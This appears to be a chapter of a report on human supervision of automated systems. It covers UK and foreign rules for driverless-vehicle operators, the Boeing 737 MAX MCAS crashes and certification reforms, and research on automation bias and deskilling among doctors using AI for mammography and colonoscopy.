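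Some authorised vehicles, such as driverless taxis and delivery vans, will not need a user-in-charge. They must instead have a licensed operator, which is responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. The authorised self-driving entity remains responsible for how the vehicle drives. The Department for Transport compares the operator to a bus company, which has to know where its vehicles are, maintain them and insure them.

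The Act sensibly does not require an employee to watch each vehicle continuously. Watching dozens of screens for rare failures is the kind of task that Mackworth's participants did badly. But "detecting problems" could range from answering a passenger's call to checking every unexpected stop, and the government has not yet made the licensing rules. According to Shoosmiths' *The UK's roadmap for getting automated vehicles on the road*, the government has asked what operators need to monitor vehicles and respond to incidents, and how it should regulate remote assistance and remote driving.

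Dividing responsibility between the two companies could lead to disputes. The regulator cannot penalise the self-driving entity for a traffic infraction if the operator's failure to follow its licensing rules wholly caused it. If a taxi blocks a junction because its software failed to handle the situation and a remote employee took ten minutes to respond, each company has a reason to blame the other. The word "wholly" helps, since the self-driving entity remains answerable if it contributed to the infraction at all.

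Section 53 makes it an offence to use a vehicle on a road with nobody in a position to control it, unless an authorised driverless feature is on and a licensed operator is overseeing the journey. The offence covers a company that runs a robotaxi without a licence and a person who climbs into the back seat while a motorway feature drives. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, five if the vehicle seriously injures someone and life if it kills someone. A defendant who could not reasonably have known the facts has a defence.

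### Remote supervision in Germany and the United States

Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, requires a person to oversee driverless vehicles as a "technical supervisor". The supervisor can work from a control centre and does not have to watch a vehicle constantly. If the vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, such as crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, it proposes a manoeuvre and the supervisor decides whether to allow it. The supervisor must also switch off the driving system when the vehicle signals that this is necessary, and contact the passengers if the vehicle has stopped itself for safety.

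In Baum and Laux's terms, the supervisor is a gate for unusual manoeuvres and a switch for the rest of the journey. The vehicle must be able to stop safely without help, so a slow supervisor should cause a delay rather than a crash. The statute does not specify how many vehicles one person may supervise. It makes the vehicle's keeper responsible for ensuring that the vehicle is supervised, and the keeper's insurance must also cover the supervisor. This reduces the risk that one employee will bear the cost of a failure they could not prevent, although a careless supervisor can still be liable.

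American robotaxi companies also use remote staff. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. About half of its assistants worked in the Philippines. The assistants respond to a car's requests for guidance, such as which lane to use around an obstruction, but they do not steer it. Cruise, which has since closed its robotaxi service, reported one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars in 2023.

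A ratio of cars to assistants that works on a normal day can fail when many cars need help at once. If each of 3,000 cars needs 30 seconds of help an hour, 25 assistants will be busy on average, and 70 are plenty. If a power cut makes every car ask for 30 seconds of help every five minutes, the company needs 300. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out of action, and Waymo's cars sent so many requests for confirmation that staff could not answer them promptly. Some cars stopped and blocked traffic. A regulator should therefore ask how many staff are on duty, how long cars would wait for help in a major disruption, and what they would do while waiting.

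Employing staff abroad raises questions about communication delays, knowledge of local roads and the power to investigate. The British Act deals with the last by letting the regulator require a company to produce its workers for questioning, even if they have no other connection with the UK. The workers can attend by video. The company only has to take all reasonable steps to produce them, so the regulator could still have trouble reaching a contractor who has left.

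A 2024 California law, which took full effect in July 2026, tightened the rules on how driverless car companies respond to the police and emergency services. Police can now give the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company must also run an emergency phone line and equip its cars so that emergency crews can speak to a remote operator. When officials warn it about an emergency area, it has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area. The law does not set a ratio of staff to cars, but the two-minute limit gives companies a reason to employ enough people to respond in time, or to automate the response.

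### What is in force

Ministers have started with passenger services and marketing. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026. A week later the government opened applications for a pilot scheme that lets companies run driverless taxi and bus services before the full system is ready. Services that resemble taxis need consent from local authorities or transport bodies. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) considers road danger, accessibility and dealings with the emergency services among the criteria for consent.

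In June 2026 the government published ten draft safety principles in *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation document. Self-driving cars would have to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This standard is higher than average human driving, which includes drunk and distracted drivers. The principles describe good driving, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather, but do not set a maximum crash rate. According to the consultation, British trials will for some time be too small to show whether cars have met a numerical target. That is a fair point, but without such a target the minister has to judge from tests and simulations whether a car is safe enough.

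The consultation closed in September 2026. The roads minister told Parliament that the final principles would follow in 2027 (Lightwood, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). The government expects to complete the full regulatory framework by late 2027 (Beyond the Vote, *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport*, 2026).

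The marketing rules start earlier, on 7 January 2027. Companies will no longer be able to use words such as "self-driving", "driverless" or "autonomous" to sell a car to British consumers unless the government has listed or authorised it as able to drive itself. Simmons & Simmons note that companies can still use "autonomous emergency braking" for a single feature. "Autopilot" is not on the list of restricted words, but the Act also more broadly makes it an offence to market a car in a way likely to mislead people into thinking it can safely drive itself. This addresses the confusion American regulators complained about in Tesla's case.

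Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying passengers in London's first robotaxi service on 3 September 2026, with a licensed driver behind the wheel and approval for up to 15 cars in a one-year trial, according to *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* (Nordqvist, 2026). *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that the cars operate as private hire vehicles, which by law need a human driver, and that no operator had yet used the permit route for driverless services at the launch. None of the cars is authorised under the Act, so their drivers have no immunity and must watch the road, as Vasquez had to in Tempe.

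## Boeing 737 MAX: certification that counted on pilots to respond

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed soon after take-off, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, false readings from one sensor caused an automatic function to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise such a failure and respond correctly within about four seconds. The aircraft would not issue a takeover request, and Boeing had left the function out of the pilots' manual.

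### How the function worked

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up further when the nose was already high. Boeing countered this with software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots also trim the aircraft by adjusting the stabiliser, to hold a steady path without constantly pushing or pulling on the control column.

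MCAS relied on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle gets too high, the wing stalls. The aircraft had a sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight, according to the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes what happened next:

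1. If the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and the sensor reading passed a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down. On the accident flights, the first movement lasted nine or ten seconds.
2. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel.
3. If the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

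When the sensor worked, its reading fell as the nose came down, and MCAS returned the stabiliser to its original position. But if the sensor read 20° too high, the reading stayed above the threshold, and MCAS activated again each time the pilots reset it by correcting the trim.

### The four-second assumption

Aircraft manufacturers rate each possible failure by how serious its effects would be. The rating determines how rare the failure has to be and how much backup the system needs. On the usual scale, a "major" failure is allowed at most once in 100,000 flight hours, and a "catastrophic" one at most once in a billion. Boeing rated unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major.

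That rating depended on the pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, often has test pilots allow one second to recognise a failure and three more before reacting. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from two US agencies and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that these four seconds became a design assumption for the MAX. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27° a second, so the stabiliser would move 1.08° before the pilots responded, which they should be able to handle.

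Boeing expected pilots to hold the nose up with the control column and trim the aircraft back. If the stabiliser kept moving, they would follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes turning off the electric trim with two cutout switches. Because Boeing rated the failure as only "major", it did not have to give MCAS a second sensor or analyse in detail what could set it off. This left the pilots as the main protection against a false reading from the single sensor. Chemical plant engineers assign a probability of failure to an operator in this position, but Boeing treated the pilots as completely reliable in its analysis.

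Boeing's simulator tests also made the failure easier to recognise than it would be in service. Engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but they did not simulate the faulty sensor or the other alarms it would cause. Indonesian investigators found that the tests covered a movement of 0.6°, the original limit at high speed, but not the 2.5° that MCAS could command at low speed.

Boeing judged repeated activations to be no worse than one, assuming that pilots would fully restore the trim each time. But if pilots reverse only 1.5° of each 2.5° movement, the stabiliser is 3° out of position after three activations and 5° after five.

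Boeing had some contrary evidence. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found a 2012 email about a simulator test in which one company pilot, helped by a colleague, responded in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds and called the result "catastrophic". This finding appeared in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but Boeing could find no record of giving them to the FAA. The test shows that a professional test pilot could take more than twice the assumed time. Because it involved a tightening turn rather than a climb after take-off, it does not show how long the accident crews had.

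Engineers also raised concerns. In December 2015, one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test pilot found MCAS working against his trim inputs, another wrote that a pilot who countered it could end up badly out of trim, though he did not otherwise consider this a safety problem. Participants in a meeting that month concluded that no redesign was needed.

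The FAA was poorly placed to challenge these decisions. It had delegated much of the certification to a Boeing unit of about 1,500 people, while its office overseeing Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had scattered its description of MCAS across several documents and had not updated the safety analysis after extending MCAS to low speeds. Boeing told the NTSB that pilots had reassessed the hazard in a simulator at that stage and left the rating unchanged.

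### What the crews faced

| | Boeing's assessment | Lion Air flight 610 | Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to first activation | Within about 4 seconds | After about 8 seconds | Captain began trimming after about 12 seconds |
| Number of activations | One, or several that pilots fully corrected | More than 20 | Four |
| Other warnings | None in the simulator tests | Stall warning, conflicting speeds and altitudes | The same, plus a general caution alert |
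| Information about MCAS | Not considered necessary | None in the manual or training | An FAA directive on the symptoms and procedure |

As the Lion Air jet left the runway on 29 October 2018, the captain's control column began to shake, falsely warning of a stall. His speed and altitude readings also conflicted with the first officer's. A single angle-of-attack sensor, which a repair shop had set about 21° too high, caused all these symptoms. Boeing had intended a message to appear when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but it did not work on this aircraft.

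The first officer struggled to find the right checklist while air traffic control gave the crew eight changes of heading. The captain kept correcting the trim, then handed over control without explaining that the trim needed repeated correction. The first officer's corrections were too small. By the end, the force needed on the control column had passed 100 pounds (45 kg), and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

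The South China Morning Post's *Indonesia’s Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX* describes a later simulator test in which the column became "too heavy" to move after two uncorrected activations. Boeing had reasoned that pulling on the column would be enough.

The Ethiopian crew had more information, because nine days after the first crash the FAA had ordered airlines to add a description of the symptoms to the flight manual and tell pilots to use the cutout switches. The pilots discussed the switches after the second activation and apparently used them. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, and they had to correct this by turning a wheel by hand, which becomes hard at high speed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce the forces on this wheel.

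The flight data show two brief electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests that the crew had turned the power back on. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time, and all 157 people on board died in the crash.

Leaving MCAS out of the manual also affected what pilots learned in training. The FAA board that decided how much training pilots needed did not fully understand the function. Boeing had assumed that MAX pilots would have experience on the previous 737. But some airlines bought the MAX as their first 737, and the Ethiopian first officer had gone straight to it as a new pilot.

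### What investigators concluded about the assumptions

Indonesian investigators concluded that Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond followed industry guidance but were wrong. The NTSB similarly found that the safety assessment had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. It recommended that the FAA develop tested methods for checking such assumptions and require aircraft to show crews which action matters most.

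The Joint Authorities Technical Review looked for the origin of the four-second assumption and found no study that supported it. FAA guidance already used the three-second reaction time in 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. Automation has since become more reliable, and complacency research suggests that pilots will watch it less closely. Test pilots also know which failure is coming and what to do about it. The panel cited a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer to respond than the guidance assumes, even when they expected the problem.

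Existing guidance required manufacturers to justify a recognition time only if it was less than one second. The panel recommended that manufacturers provide evidence for the time allowed for each failure. It also found that Boeing had broken its own design instructions by relying on pilots before trying to remove the hazard or add a technical safeguard.

More alarms would not necessarily have helped. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) recommends designing each signal with the others in mind, because one can mask another. On Lion Air 610, the noise of the shaking control column may have hidden the sound of the trim wheel turning, one of the cues Boeing expected pilots to notice.

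### Did the crews' performance contribute?

The best evidence that a crew could cope is the Lion Air jet's previous flight, when the pilots faced the same sensor fault, used the cutout switches and landed safely. On the accident flight, the crew coordinated badly, and investigators found that some of the pilots' difficulties had already appeared in training. The Ethiopian Airlines crew left the engines near take-off power, and the resulting speed made the trim wheel harder to turn.

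When Ethiopia published its final report in 2022, the NTSB agreed that MCAS had helped cause the crash but objected that the report neglected the crew's performance. The NTSB argued that the pilots could have recovered by following the procedures available at the time. The French accident investigation agency also wanted more attention to the crew's actions.

The reply is that certification has to protect passengers who fly with ordinary crews. Even the successful Lion Air crew needed several activations to identify the problem, although a third pilot was helping in the cockpit and an engineer had told the captain about the replacement sensor. After landing, the captain did not report the shaking column or the use of the cutout switches, so the next crew lacked the most useful information.

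One of these three crews recovered. Three cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but Boeing had treated a correct response as nearly certain. Crew performance helps explain why only one flight survived, and better training might have saved more people, but this does not justify a design in which one bad sensor could require a crew to respond that well. AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms* reports that the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, emphasised that the agency's 2019 report did not analyse the accident pilots' actions. The report's criticism of the assumptions about pilot response therefore did not depend on clearing the crews of error.

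### The redesign and the 2020 certification law

The FAA grounded the MAX in March 2019 and let it fly again in November 2020. In its review of the new design, the FAA (2021) listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands as the first two safety issues. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they differ by 5.5° or more. It activates only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it cannot move the stabiliser further than pilots can counter with the column. The FAA also required simulator training, so pilots are still part of the protection, but they no longer have to save the aircraft from a single faulty reading.

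European regulators did their own review. It started with MCAS but soon expanded to the whole flight control system and how pilots interact with it, according to the *B737 MAX Return to Service Report*.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command, including how the system works and how it can fail. The Act also limits delegation and directs the FAA to require new safety assessments for significant design changes. These assessments must use "realistic pilot response times", and manufacturers must update them when the design changes again, which Boeing had not done for MCAS.

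In 2024 the FAA revised its general rules on system safety assessments, focusing particularly on hidden failures that become dangerous when combined with another failure. A separate rule required major aircraft manufacturers to set up safety management systems, formal processes for finding and controlling hazards. Neither rule replaced the assumed four-second pilot response time with another fixed figure. That is sensible, since a pilot may notice an engine fire immediately and a misleading instrument much later, but it means that much depends on the evidence the FAA accepts in each case.

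The Act also set a deadline of December 2022, after which the FAA could not certify an airliner without a modern crew-alerting system. Boeing had not finished certifying two more MAX models by then, and Congress exempted them. In return, Boeing had to add another source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. Airlines had to fit both to existing MAX aircraft.

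### The criminal cases

In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA. Prosecutors said two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials responsible for pilot training about the extension of MCAS to low speeds. Much like the information offences in the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, the charge concerned what Boeing told its regulator rather than whether the design was unsafe.

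Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company met their conditions. About $1.77 billion of the money was compensation for airlines, $500 million went to a fund for the victims' families, and $243.6 million was a criminal penalty.

In 2024, after a panel blew off another MAX in flight, the department said Boeing had broken the agreement. The company agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms. In 2025 prosecutors reached a new agreement, under which Boeing would pay or invest about $1.1 billion and avoid a conviction. The judge doubted that this served the public interest, but he concluded that he had no authority to stop it and dismissed the case in November 2025.

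Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the 737, was the only person prosecutors charged. They accused him of defrauding the airlines that bought the aircraft by misleading the FAA about MCAS. His lawyers said that Boeing's engineers had not told him about important changes and that he was a scapegoat. A jury acquitted him of all four remaining counts in March 2022. The case partly fits Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone" because prosecutors charged one employee over a failure that involved many people's decisions. But Forkner worked on the manuals and training, and prosecutors did not charge the pilots who flew the aircraft.

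### Keeping pilots able to fly by hand

A safer MCAS does not help if pilots cannot fly the aircraft when automation switches off. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The crew did not recover, and all 228 people on board died less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected. The NTSB compares the Air France crew's difficulties with those on the MAX flights, because a series of failure messages did not help them identify the problem or the right procedure.

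However, the MAX pilots had to stop an automated system from pushing the nose down, while the Air France pilots had to fly a controllable aircraft by hand at high altitude, which they rarely did. French investigators recommended more practice in this kind of flying, including approaches to a stall and recovery.

Regulators made some of this practice mandatory. A 2013 FAA rule gave airlines until March 2019 to train pilots in simulators to recover from full stalls and to fly by hand without reliable speed readings. European rules also require pilots to train to prevent and recover from a loss of control.

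Everyday flying is less tightly regulated. In 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed, but did not require it. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2016 that the FAA was poorly placed to know how often pilots did so. Airlines have legitimate reasons to prefer the autopilot, which usually flies more precisely and leaves both pilots more time to watch for other problems. Requiring a fixed number of hand-flown hours could also encourage pilots to practise at bad moments. As a reasonable compromise, airlines could record manual flying and schedule more simulator time, including some unexpected failures, for pilots who do little of it.

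### Flights with fewer pilots at the controls

Long flights now carry extra pilots so that two can stay on duty. Aircraft manufacturers have explored leaving one pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other rests. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of this idea, which it calls "extended minimum-crew operations".

The 2025 study concluded that, with current cockpit designs, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that such flights would be as safe as today's two-pilot operations. A lone pilot could fall ill, fall asleep, or make a mistake that a colleague would have caught. The resting pilot would need time to wake up and understand the situation. Toilet breaks would also be a problem. EASA has since turned to researching whether "smart cockpit" technology can make two-pilot flights safer. Large airliners in Europe still need two pilots on duty.

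Air France 447 illustrates the difficulty of relying on a resting pilot. The captain was on a break when the autopilot disconnected, and he returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half later. By then the aircraft had stalled, and he had less than three minutes to work out why it was falling. Two pilots had been at the controls throughout, where a reduced-crew operation would have had one.

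## Doctors who read images with AI: missed errors, lost skill and malpractice

A radiologist who reads mammograms with AI can catch a machine's mistake more easily than the 737 MAX crews could, because the radiologist can look at a still image twice and nothing happens to the patient until a doctor decides. But AI can make doctors worse at their work in two ways. One is automation bias, which is following a machine's output over other evidence, even when the output is wrong. The other is deskilling, which is losing the ability to do a task unaided after a machine has been doing it or helping with it.

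Automation bias causes errors while the software is running. Deskilling matters when the software is unavailable or misses an abnormality, because only the doctor can then find it. A hospital that measures only average accuracy with the software on could overlook both problems.

### How often radiologists follow wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

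| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than six of the 12 misleading cases right on average. But software in clinical use is wrong much less than 30% of the time, and no patient depended on these readings. Every image came with advice, so the experiment does not show how the radiologists would have done alone. Correct advice may have raised their scores, which would explain some of the gap.

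In a newer Italian experiment, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, Filippo Pesapane and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI, and finally with AI and heatmaps of the areas that influenced its rating. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. Radiologists who saw a shifted rating before forming their own view followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36%). When they saw it afterwards, they changed a correct first judgement to match it in 61 of 180 (34%). Making radiologists judge the image first therefore seems to offer little protection, although it leaves a record of their original judgement.

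With heatmaps, both figures fell to about 17%. The heatmap session came last, though, so the drop may partly reflect the radiologists' earlier practice with the software.

An AI tool can also mislead a doctor by failing to mark a cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 study in which ten British readers examined 60 mammograms, first alone and six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. On the 14 cancers that the tool failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. Eye-tracking cameras showed that they also looked at slightly fewer points per second in these images. But with the tool, they correctly cleared 39% of the healthy cases that it had wrongly marked, up from 21% when they read alone.

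Suppose 60 women in a screening programme have cancer, and the software marks 54 of the cancers and misses six. If doctors' detection rate for those six falls from 71% to 39%, they miss about two more cancers. The programme makes up for this if the software's marks raise detection of the other 54 by about four percentage points. Automation bias can therefore be severe in the cases the software gets wrong even when the programme finds more cancers overall.

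### Experience, training and second opinions

Experience helped more in a study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine doctors read 20 scans with and without AI. When the software falsely reported an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. Among very experienced readers, it stayed at 63%. Each group had only three readers, so this does not show that senior doctors are immune, and the mammography results suggest they are not.

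Doctors trained to evaluate AI output critically can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that covered this skill. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. One group received the recommendations unaltered, while the other received deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The second group's average score for diagnostic reasoning was 73%, against 85% for the first. The course may have reduced the effect of the errors, but the trial can't show whether it did, because all the doctors had taken it.

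Attaching a warning to each recommendation helped somewhat. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, another randomised trial, 72 doctors faced a similar test. Half also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation. The researchers produced the ratings by averaging the judgements of three other AI models. The doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher. However, doctors may come to trust the traffic light as uncritically as they trusted the recommendation. If all the models make the same mistake, a green light would make that mistake more convincing.

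AI may not be the main reason doctors follow wrong advice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice and attributed it either to AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced the doctors' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Replacing the software with a second doctor's opinion would therefore not remove this bias, though a colleague may make different mistakes.

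### The Swedish trial that reduced human reading

The best evidence that AI's benefits can outweigh these errors comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest.

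| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, from roughly two readings per woman to just over one. Sánchez reports that in an early analysis of 80,033 women, slightly more were recalled for further tests when AI was used (2.2% against 2.0%), but the false-positive rate was the same, at 1.5%.

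Interval cancers appear between one screening and the next. They are a useful check because radiologists missed some of them. *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (epocrates, 2026) reports that the rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the trial's test for being no worse than double reading, but it does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers.

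AI-supported screening found an extra 1.4 cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers therefore probably would not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have harmed the woman. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

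MASAI strongly supports using one radiologist instead of two to read most mammograms. At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the trial, so it does not support leaving any to AI alone. The trial also did not test how well radiologists could read without AI after getting used to it.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

The most direct evidence on that question comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

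In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and from then on the date of an examination determined whether they used it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change, when the doctors were still getting used to the software.

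| | Examinations | With at least one adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), a relative fall of 21%. After adjusting for patients' age and sex, the researchers calculated an odds ratio of 0.69. This is a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma, not in the detection rate. Odds compare examinations that found an adenoma with those that did not. They were 226 to 569 before and 145 to 503 after, which gives an unadjusted ratio of 0.73.

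The fall is large enough to matter to patients if AI caused it, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. The researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel.

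They adjusted for the differences they could measure, some of which would have made adenomas more likely to be found in the later group. For example, that group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas. But Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks that unmeasured differences probably remain. She also notes that the paper does not make clear whether the trial had randomly assigned all the later patients to an examination without AI.

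In the study, detection without AI fell, and using AI partly restored it. Deskilling would produce this pattern, but so would later patients having fewer adenomas. A comparison with similar centres that did not introduce AI could have separated the two explanations. If the detection rate at those centres had also fallen by four points that winter, AI would account for only about two points of the study's six-point drop.

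Other details give mixed evidence of deskilling. Most of the doctors got worse, and only four improved. But rates fell furthest at the centres where they had started highest, which often happens by chance after an unusually good period. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed almost the same, so any extra growths the doctors missed seem to have been less dangerous ones.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. This would be a change in effort rather than a loss of ability, and it could happen within three months, even to doctors with decades of experience. It might reverse quickly once the software was removed.

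### Later studies of doctors' skills

To test whether such an effect lasts, researchers in a Norwegian trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). They counted the examinations in which doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

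| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more while they had the software, and neither group was significantly worse after losing it. However, when researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, those doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Both results could be right if doctors are less attentive while they have regular access to AI and recover afterwards. The inexperienced Norwegians were also gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

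A Japanese study is closer to the Polish situation, because its doctors kept using AI. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura and colleagues followed one hospital for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Unaided detection did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates improved. This makes rapid, general deskilling less likely, though experience gained over the three years could again have offset a loss of skill.

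*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the study's results, raises a different worry. Doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers in the rooms without AI, and the letter suggests that the software may distract doctors with tiny growths. However, the hospital did not assign patients at random, so the two groups may have differed in ways that the researchers' matching missed.

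The Polish results could also change how we interpret earlier trials of AI. Yuichi Mori, a senior author of the Polish study who also worked on the Norwegian one, said in The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* that AI may have looked good in those trials partly because using it had made the doctors worse at unaided examinations. A large American study avoids most of this problem by comparing different hospitals. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that the study covered over 334,000 colonoscopies at 42 randomly chosen veterans' facilities with AI and 97 without it. Detection was higher with AI whatever the doctor's skill level.

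AI therefore probably helps many doctors find more adenomas. It is still unclear whether it weakens their work without AI. No study has repeated the Polish one with a comparison group of centres that never had AI. The Norwegian and Japanese results are evidence against a large, lasting loss of skill.

### The standard of care and the doctor's two risks

Malpractice is negligence by a professional. The standard of care is what a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would have done in the circumstances, and expert witnesses usually explain it to the court. Missing a cancer is not automatically negligent, since competent radiologists miss some that look obvious in hindsight.

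A radiologist who accepts a wrong AI output may be liable if a competent colleague would have noticed the error. The software's mistake is not a complete defence, because the radiologist's job was to read the image. A radiologist who overrides a correct output may also be liable for ignoring a warning, and the patient's lawyer can show the court the mark the software put on the tumour. Sánchez adds that AI is not yet customary enough for a doctor to be negligent merely for working without it. Results like MASAI's could change that.

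Radiologists also routinely overrule the software. Suppose it marks 50 of every 1,000 mammograms, and five of those 50 women have cancer. A radiologist who reads perfectly will overrule it 45 times. One who overrules it a 46th time, for a woman who does have cancer, has made the same kind of decision as before, but that patient has a record of the software being right.

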